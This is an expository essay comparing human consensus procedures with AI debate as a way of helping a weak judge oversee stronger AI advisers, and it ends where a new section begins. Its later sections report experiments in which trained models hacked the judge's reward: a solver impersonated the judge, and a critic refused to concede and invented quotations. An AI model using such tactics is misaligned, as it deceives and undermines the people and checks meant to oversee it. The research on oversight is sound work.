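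## What consensus procedures keep and what they drop

The politicians who objected to the climate chapter had to improvise a veto. Many institutions give people who disagree a formal veto by requiring them all to accept a text before anyone else sees it. These procedures differ in who must agree, what they must agree to, and what happens to a statement they don't agree on.

### Anonymous rounds and a known answer

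In the *Delphi method*, a coordinator puts the same questions to a panel of experts who do not know who the other members are. Each expert answers with reasons, the coordinator circulates a summary, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in 1949 to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Because the experts are anonymous, they can abandon a bad answer without embarrassment, and they cannot rely on rank instead of argument.

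No panel member can strike out what another has written. In the version used in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), the whole panel sees everyone's reasons after the first round. From then on, only members who differ from the most common answer have to justify their answers. The panel therefore hears dissenters' reasons, but the rule places an extra burden on them, and a judge who receives only the final answer never learns what they said.

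Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether such a panel could improve expert testimony. They invented a theft case in which face-recognition software had identified the defendant as someone who used a certain stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used it. The software correctly flagged 99% of those people and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The probability that the defendant had used the stairwell was therefore

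$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.11} = 50\%.$$

The panel consisted of 12 RAND employees with doctorates in relevant fields. Ten gave the right answer in the first round, and the other two gave it in the second. Only one of those two was persuaded by the other panellists' reasons, and the other reached the right answer without referring to them.

The researchers then put the question to 580 people recruited through scientific societies, more than half of whom had served as expert witnesses. A little under half answered before seeing the panel's conclusion, and 88% of them were wrong. Those who had been expert witnesses did worse than the rest. Those who had answered first could change their answers after learning that 12 scientists had unanimously settled on 50%, and their average error fell from 33.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

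That improvement is small for people who had just read the correct answer. Someone who picked a number between 0 and 100 at random would be off by 25 points on average. The evidence is also weaker in comparisons between different people. Participants who saw the panel's answer first did 3.5 points better than those who had not seen it. When the researchers left out 98 people who had apparently misread the question, this difference disappeared, but the improvement within the same people remained.

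A more serious limitation is that the consensus was correct by design. Wong and colleagues wrote a problem with one mathematical solution and chose panellists whose training should have let them find it. No participants saw a wrong consensus, so the experiment cannot show whether those who changed their answers recognised the right solution or simply deferred to 12 scientists. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that social persuasion may explain the result. Showing another group a unanimous wrong answer of 90% would have helped to separate the two explanations. If that group had moved just as far towards 90%, the panel's agreement would have explained the shift, regardless of whether its answer was correct.

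### The fact that only one member knows

Members of a Delphi panel write down their answers before they can influence each other, whereas most committees talk first. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) studied what can go wrong when groups talk first. In one of their examples, three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing.

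| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A |

Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because no member can see from their own facts that A is better. The three would find out if each mentioned everything they knew. But suppose each member mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%. A fact that all three know then comes up 66% of the time ($1 - 0.7^3$), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the discussion will contain 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, even if nobody is trying to win. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, since people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

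In one experiment, groups of four students chose a student president from three invented candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had only four good points. When every student read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student knew only two of that candidate's good points but all four of the bad ones. Together, the four students had all the facts, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

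Discussion could even strengthen the error. In groups designed to favour the same rival from the start, support for that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. The students remembered more of the favourite's good points afterwards, although most of them had read those points beforehand. However, they had to discuss the descriptions from memory because the experimenters had taken them away. Advisers with their files open should forget less, though they may still choose to mention the wrong things.

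Stasser and Titus had hoped that disagreement would help, so in some groups they gave two students information that favoured one rival candidate and gave the other two information that favoured the other rival. This did not make groups choose the best candidate more often. But in a larger experiment with 135 groups of three, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups that began by disagreeing solved the problem more often than groups that began by agreeing on a wrong option. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that assigning people to argue for different options also brings out more facts, both those everyone knows and those only one person knows. Hearing a fact is still not enough, because people tend to discount facts that contradict their first preference.

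In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models also fail at such tasks.

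Nobody in these experiments had a motive to hide anything, so two honest dosing reviewers could leave out the pharmacy imports just as easily. If only one has read the import log, they may spend their time on the ward form, which both know well, and sign a brief that omits the imports. The separate lists in the two-stage procedure would prevent this if the reviewer who read the log realises that it matters.

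### Criticism on the way to agreement

The hidden-profile experiments mostly let groups talk as they liked. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three sets of instructions for groups that had to recommend a business strategy.

Some groups worked by consensus, discussing the problem until everyone could accept a recommendation. Others used *devil's advocacy*, in which half of the group makes a recommendation and the other half attacks it without having to offer an alternative. The rest used *dialectical inquiry*, in which one half makes a recommendation, the other half builds a rival one from opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate them.

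Both methods that involved conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. So advisers who are comfortable with a joint brief may not have criticised it enough.

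The groups that argued also eventually had to settle on one recommendation. The experiment therefore supports arguing before agreeing, whereas in the Tax Court and the two-stage procedure for the dosing change, agreement comes first. It does not show that a judge would have done better by listening to the argument than by reading the final recommendation.

A later analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), suggests why consensus did worse. It compared each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than the average of their members, but consensus groups did not. A judge who received a consensus group's recommendation would have gained little over one who picked a single member's recommendation at random.

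*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of these methods spanning half a century. The experiments, mostly with students meeting face to face, favour devil's advocacy, while studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005), an experiment on groups that communicated only by computer, found no difference in effectiveness between dialectical inquiry and consensus. AI advisers also communicate in writing, so this result may apply to them better than those of the face-to-face experiments. Fjermestad warns that there are too few studies of groups communicating by computer to generalise.

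### Briefing papers that opponents have vetted

Both sides can also approve a text that doesn't hide their disagreement. In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a committee of people with opposed interests in the subject vets a briefing paper. A random sample of citizens then fill in a questionnaire, read the paper, discuss it in small groups, question experts with opposing views and fill in the questionnaire again.

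The committee members have to accept that the facts are right and that the paper fairly presents the main arguments for and against each option, but they do not have to agree on the best policy. An environmental group on the committee cannot remove the industry's argument just because it thinks the argument is bad, but it can ask for a reply to be printed beside it. The paper can include a claim that half the committee rejects, as long as readers can see whose claim it is.

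Electricity companies in Texas commissioned eight such polls in the late 1990s, with consumer and environmental groups among the advisers on the briefing materials. According to Fishkin, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%. The participants clearly took in something new, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the briefing materials from that of the discussions and the experts, or show whether the new opinions were better founded.

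The method also depends heavily on who sits on the committee. If no member holds a certain view, nobody will insist that the paper include the arguments for it. For the dosing change, a committee of software engineers might approve a carefully balanced paper that never mentions how busy a ward is at night.

### A summary that governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, applies a stricter rule to a much more contested text. Scientists write its long reports and draft a short *Summary for Policymakers* for each. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line by consensus, so a few determined governments can keep a sentence out. The scientists can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report. Because both sides have a veto, the summary would probably contain few false statements but omit a lot.

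The 2014 summary on *mitigation*, meaning ways to limit climate change, fits that expectation. The draft that delegates discussed in Berlin contained graphs of emissions for countries grouped by income. They showed that emissions had recently grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Some governments feared that this grouping would influence who had to make cuts under the treaty that became the Paris Agreement. The graphs were accurate, but the delegates removed them from the summary.

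The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead work on the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that the delegates had deleted almost 75% of the section's text. By his account, they would approve the section only once it contained nothing that made any government uncomfortable. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. Stavins was defending his own team's work, but a unanimity rule would be expected to produce the pattern he describes.

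The lost text does bring a benefit, because a government that has approved every line cannot easily dismiss the summary later. The loss is also limited, since line-by-line approval does not extend to the full report. The graphs stayed in the longer documents, where anyone could find them. Without those documents, outsiders could hardly have told what had been cut to reach agreement. But a minister who reads only the summary would not know from it that graphs had been removed. In the two-stage procedure, the dosing official would at least see the refused statements.

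### Notes that both camps must rate as helpful

The social network X uses an algorithm to find agreement among people who never negotiate. Volunteers write *Community Notes* that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X once used a majority rule to decide which notes to show, but replaced it with a *bridging algorithm*, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). A note now needs at least five ratings and approval from people with different perspectives. The algorithm infers those perspectives only from how people have rated other notes, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*.

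Wojcik and colleagues described the basic formula in 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch. The algorithm predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater usually is. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures how helpful people find the note after the algorithm adjusts for their viewpoints. X shows the note only if $i_n$ is high enough.

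Suppose a note has 100 raters, 80 from one camp and 20 from another, and all of the 80 but none of the 20 find it helpful. A second note has the same raters, and 60% of each camp find it helpful. A majority rule would rank the first note higher, by 80% to 60%. Score each helpful rating as 1 and each unhelpful rating as 0, put the camps at $+1$ and $-1$ on the scale, and set $\mu$ and $i_u$ to zero. The first note then has an $i_n$ of 0.5 and the second has 0.6, so the bridging rule ranks the second higher.

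This rule works well against slanted notes, because a large camp cannot get one approved by numbers alone. But the formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so it can approve a false note that both camps like or reject a true one that embarrasses one camp. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the rule can suppress fact-checks of politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

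Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined about 1.8 million notes written up to mid-2025 and found that only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30% of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as their status changed.

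Raters seldom reject a note outright. In languages with more than 1,000 notes, an average of 10.9% of notes were rated helpful and fewer than 3% unhelpful, while the rest received neither rating, according to *Community Notes* (2025). Politics cannot fully explain this, because *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 88% of notes on health also failed to collect enough votes. A reader therefore learns very little from the absence of a note, because the post may be accurate, one camp may have refused to endorse a true correction, or too few people may have rated a proposed note.

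Agreement also takes time. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Research cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) found a median of 18.1 hours, so some very late notes probably raise the average. It also found that reposts have an average half-life of 6.25 hours. If reposting falls off exponentially, a typical post will have received about 87% of its reposts before a note appears at 18.1 hours. A published note can still reduce further sharing, by about half in studies cited by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues.

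More writers would not solve the problem. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose by 59% but ratings barely changed, so the average note received 35% fewer ratings. X already lets AI agents submit notes, and in one field test raters preferred these to human-written notes on the same posts. Arora and colleagues point out that the scarce resource is increasingly raters' attention.

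Arora and colleagues suggest reusing notes that have already passed. Of 340 claims corrected on X, they found 41% on Bluesky, another social network. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared when a helpful note already existed. But a note that was right about one post can mislead readers of another. In one of their examples, a note correcting today's temperature seems to fit a post about tomorrow's forecast. Stipulations carry the same risk, which is one reason the Tax Court confines each one to the case in which the parties made it.

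### Agreeing on a test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing views agree on a study that could settle their dispute, ideally before any of them knows the result. They do not have to agree on a conclusion, so neither side can block a finding just because it is unwelcome, although either can object to a method it considers unfair.

One such collaboration was about money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising past that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being* in 2023.

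They searched Killingsworth's data again for a group of unhappy people for whom more money stopped helping, and found one. Among the least happy people, happiness levelled off at about $100,000. Among happier people it kept rising with income, and in the happiest group the rise accelerated. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked at averages. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions that most people answered positively, so their survey could detect unhappiness but not distinguish moderately happy people from very happy ones.

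Each side had been partly right, and the joint paper explained both mistakes. It was more informative than either earlier paper, whereas the text the IPCC delegates agreed on was less informative than the draft. But the conditions were unusually good, because both sides accepted the same large dataset and neither had a client who would lose money. Both sides also assumed that people's own reports are a good measure of happiness, so their test could not expose a mistake in that assumption.

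The parties can also agree on the wrong test. If the dosing reviewers settled their dispute about the nurses by trying the confirmation screen on rested volunteers in a quiet room, they might get a clear result but learn little about how nurses would respond to the screen on a busy ward.

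## When AI debate helps a weak judge

In most court cases nobody knows for certain which side was right, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was well advised. Researchers who study AI debate avoid this problem by having AI advisers argue over questions with known answers in front of a weaker judge, then counting the correct verdicts. The results depend heavily on what the judge can see and what the researchers compare debate with.

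### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments, in 2022, used difficult questions about long texts. Short debates did not make judges more accurate, as Carro and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear success a year later. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each round, the debaters could show the judge passages totaling about 2% of an average story. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancy sessions. When GPT-4 did the arguing,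 judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

With newer models and the same kind of hidden story, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found large gains:

| Judge | No adviser | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The experimenters also made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to win. This made the model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* showed that training models to win such debates can make the judge more accurate.

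Hiding the story makes debate look better. A judge who has not read it can do little more than guess, so the judge learns something from every genuine quotation. Opposing debaters will quote passages for both answers, but a consultant who must defend the wrong one has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from assessing arguments better. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could read the text. The official in the dosing case has a different problem, because the complete program is no help to someone who cannot read code.

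*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both situations, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. But debate reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks the results were mixed. A consultant who is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than no consultant at all, so beating consultancy does not show that debate helps the judge.

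### A consultant who is usually right

The same problem affects a study of people with strong beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease as true or false. Each judge gave a first verdict, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued a randomly chosen side, and then gave a final verdict.

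| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The abstract reports that debate improved mainstream judges' scores by 15.2 points. That figure is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy lowered their scores. Mainstream judges switched from the right verdict to the wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics' final scores did not differ significantly between the two methods.

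The study's detailed figures make it possible to estimate how a better consultant would have done. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant is right with probability $p$, the judge's expected accuracy is

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p).$$

This reaches debate's 70% when $p$ is about 0.7. So if these judges had reacted to it in the same way, a consultant who was right more than 70% of the time would have served them at least as well as the debates did. They could also have matched debate by believing everything such a consultant told them, but then they would have repeated all of the consultant's mistakes, which oversight is meant to catch.

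In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions each person received. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. Everyone could then question a model before deciding.

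Those who had read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the others 69%, but the first group did not improve significantly more from first guess to final answer. Anyone who had accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, and it made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy when the model was wrong, so that comparison needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, two-sided advice is most useful when the model is wrong, which is when it matters most to a supervisor, even though it barely changes average accuracy.

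In a second study, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online for about 20 minutes each, after reading the model's answer. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model, but it did not help (73% correct with it, 74% without). After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues connect this with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that people were similarly drawn to wrong answers with convincing explanations. An official who hears that a dosing reviewer is usually right could spend twenty minutes checking its claims and become more confident in one that is wrong.

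### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed both features that had made debate look more effective. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed and explained why. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out an abstract rule and produce the correct grid.

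A judge can reach high accuracy on such tasks by approving nearly everything, so the researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge rightly gave that verdict, $FP$ the times it wrongly gave it, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

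The table shows how much debate changed this score, in points out of 100, and how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Advisers | Judge | Change with debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
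| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. The first fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, which raised the score for consultancy. A fair range for the three successful pairings is therefore 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the judge wrongly approved bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and wrongly rejected good ones about as often as before.

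Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the split. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has seen only the answer. In the two failed pairings, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

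The judge also has to check the critic's claims, for example by tracing the program on an input where the critic says it fails. In the failed pairings, the judge often just reported that the critic disagreed. The drop from 82% to 31% is worrying because it means a second opinion led the judge to check less itself. The dosing official cannot trace a program at all and would need a demonstration instead.

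The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show which condition matters more. The judge also added little to the critic's work. In the successful pairings, it scored within three points of the critic, so it could have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict. That would be safe only if the critic were trustworthy. The critics in this experiment were free to agree, and nobody had trained them to win.

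Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as one who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. The gain came from one independent check of the answer. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which successive replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Elasky and colleagues suggest scoring answers with less computation by having the critic check each answer once before the judge decides. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

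*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that also covers mathematics, describes the pattern as a minimum level of capability the judge must reach. A commenter on the summary pointed out that the advisers and the judge always came from the same model family, so a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test mixed families. But Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families did little to reduce false agreement, so doing so may not solve the problem.

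### What debate did for people and for weaker models

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

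The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. People who heard a single consultant did not improve, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learned something from the debates, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found results in the same direction, which makes the conclusion about human judges more secure.

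Model judges that started without any planted beliefs gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, answered many questions correctly before the debate but did no better than chance afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after a consultant's argument. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a skilled argument for the wrong side could mainly confuse them. This fits the earlier experiments, in which debate worked best when the judge could not see the text.

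The researchers also used instructions to give some models beliefs, some true and some false. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4's answers follow these beliefs more often. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the planted belief was true, and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Debate had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the belief was false, raising its accuracy from 4% to 20%. Rahman and colleagues had found that model judges imitating particular kinds of people were more accurate than human judges (78.5% against 70.1%), but the judges with planted beliefs here did no better than people.

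Carro and colleagues also tested how several judges do when they read the same debate. Among people, a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65% of the time, compared with 46% before the debate. Talking it over after the debate did not help. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Even when most of the panel had started with a true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

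In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with varied personas, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. These were judges, not advisers, but two copies of a model that have to sign a joint brief could face similar pressure to conform.

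### When the advisers train on the judge's verdicts

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers asked existing models to argue. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, but training can also teach models the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

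The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. In the one-sided baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted. If the solver received a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$. The same model learned both roles. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

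In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. It still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

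At its best, the baseline solver got 72.6% of new problems right, the solver trained by debate 74.7%, and a solver trained with the answer key 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. A method whose accuracy stays at its peak is therefore much safer than one whose accuracy collapses soon afterwards.

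The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits kept the contest balanced. They believe that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge. But a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious handicap in a review of a large program.

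The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it almost never conceded, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Critics given openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. Telling two advisers to write an honest joint brief will probably not be enough either if the reward favours something else.

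Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not learned to deceive the judge. A reply probably helps more when the critic has an incentive to mislead and the judge cannot detect false claims alone.

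In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but their critics learned to win with spurious objections and misled the judge more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task. They say Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, which led the researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially. Nobody has tested that explanation. Kenton and colleagues' critics also misled the judge until the length limit stopped them, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

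It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the one-sided baseline. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a substitute for training that takes less compute. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated picking the ones most likely to win. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, but picking the most effective critiques brought no further measurable benefit.

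In the same experiment, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main results come from only 28 questions. Picking among existing answers also cannot produce the new tricks that a model may discover in training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method may have put too little pressure on the judge for a stronger critic to matter.

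All of this training used problems whose answers a program can check, and Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of them alone. In their summary of the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what developers want from AI is harder to define, such as code that not only passes its tests but is easy to maintain. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one without a definite answer to check it against.

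### The comparison these experiments left out

None of these researchers gave the judge a joint brief. Elasky and colleagues came closest by letting the critic agree with the proposer, but the judge then read two separate endorsements instead of one shared text. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study read arguments for both answers, but no adviser had to concede anything to the other. The experiments therefore compare debate with one-sided advice or with no advice. To compare arguing with agreeing, researchers would have to give the same two advisers the same questions, then have one group of judges read their debate and another read their joint brief.

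## The direct test: AI advisers who may agree against AI advisers who must argue

Jiang and colleagues came closest to comparing agreed briefings with adversarial argument. They gave the same pairs of AI advisers the same questions and had each pair either argue to the end or try to settle the disagreement before a weak judge chose an answer. The advisers could agree on an answer, but they did not write a joint brief.

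### Settling a disagreement turn by turn

Disagreement Resolution starts when two advisers have answered a multiple-choice question independently and given different answers. In each turn, each adviser reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It then lists every point of conflict, such as a number, a concept or an unstated assumption, and says whose argument is stronger on each. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, writes out its reasoning again in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The advisers respond at the same time, so neither sees the other's new response before writing its own.

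The conversation stops when both advisers give the same answer, or after five turns. The judge then sees each adviser's final answer and reasoning, and whether they agree, and it can override their agreement. In the debate condition, the advisers also have five turns, but each must defend its first answer throughout.

One question asked how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and which of five intermediate results was correct. The solution is $(3 + 3/7) \times 7 = 24$, so the right choice is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 found it at the start. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered $3 \times 7 + 3 = 24$, which leaves out a 7.

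In the first turn, each adviser adopted the other's answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 called its own correct solution "overly complex". In the second turn, both switched back. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 kept its answer and pointed out that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the four numbers. GPT-4o then moved to 3/7, and the judge accepted the result. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, the two would have agreed on the wrong answer, 6, and the conversation would have ended.

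The advisers can both settle on the right answer (a *truth consensus*) or on the same wrong answer (an *agreement trap*). If they still disagree after five turns, the judge has to choose between them, as it would after a debate.

### How often the advisers' agreements must be right

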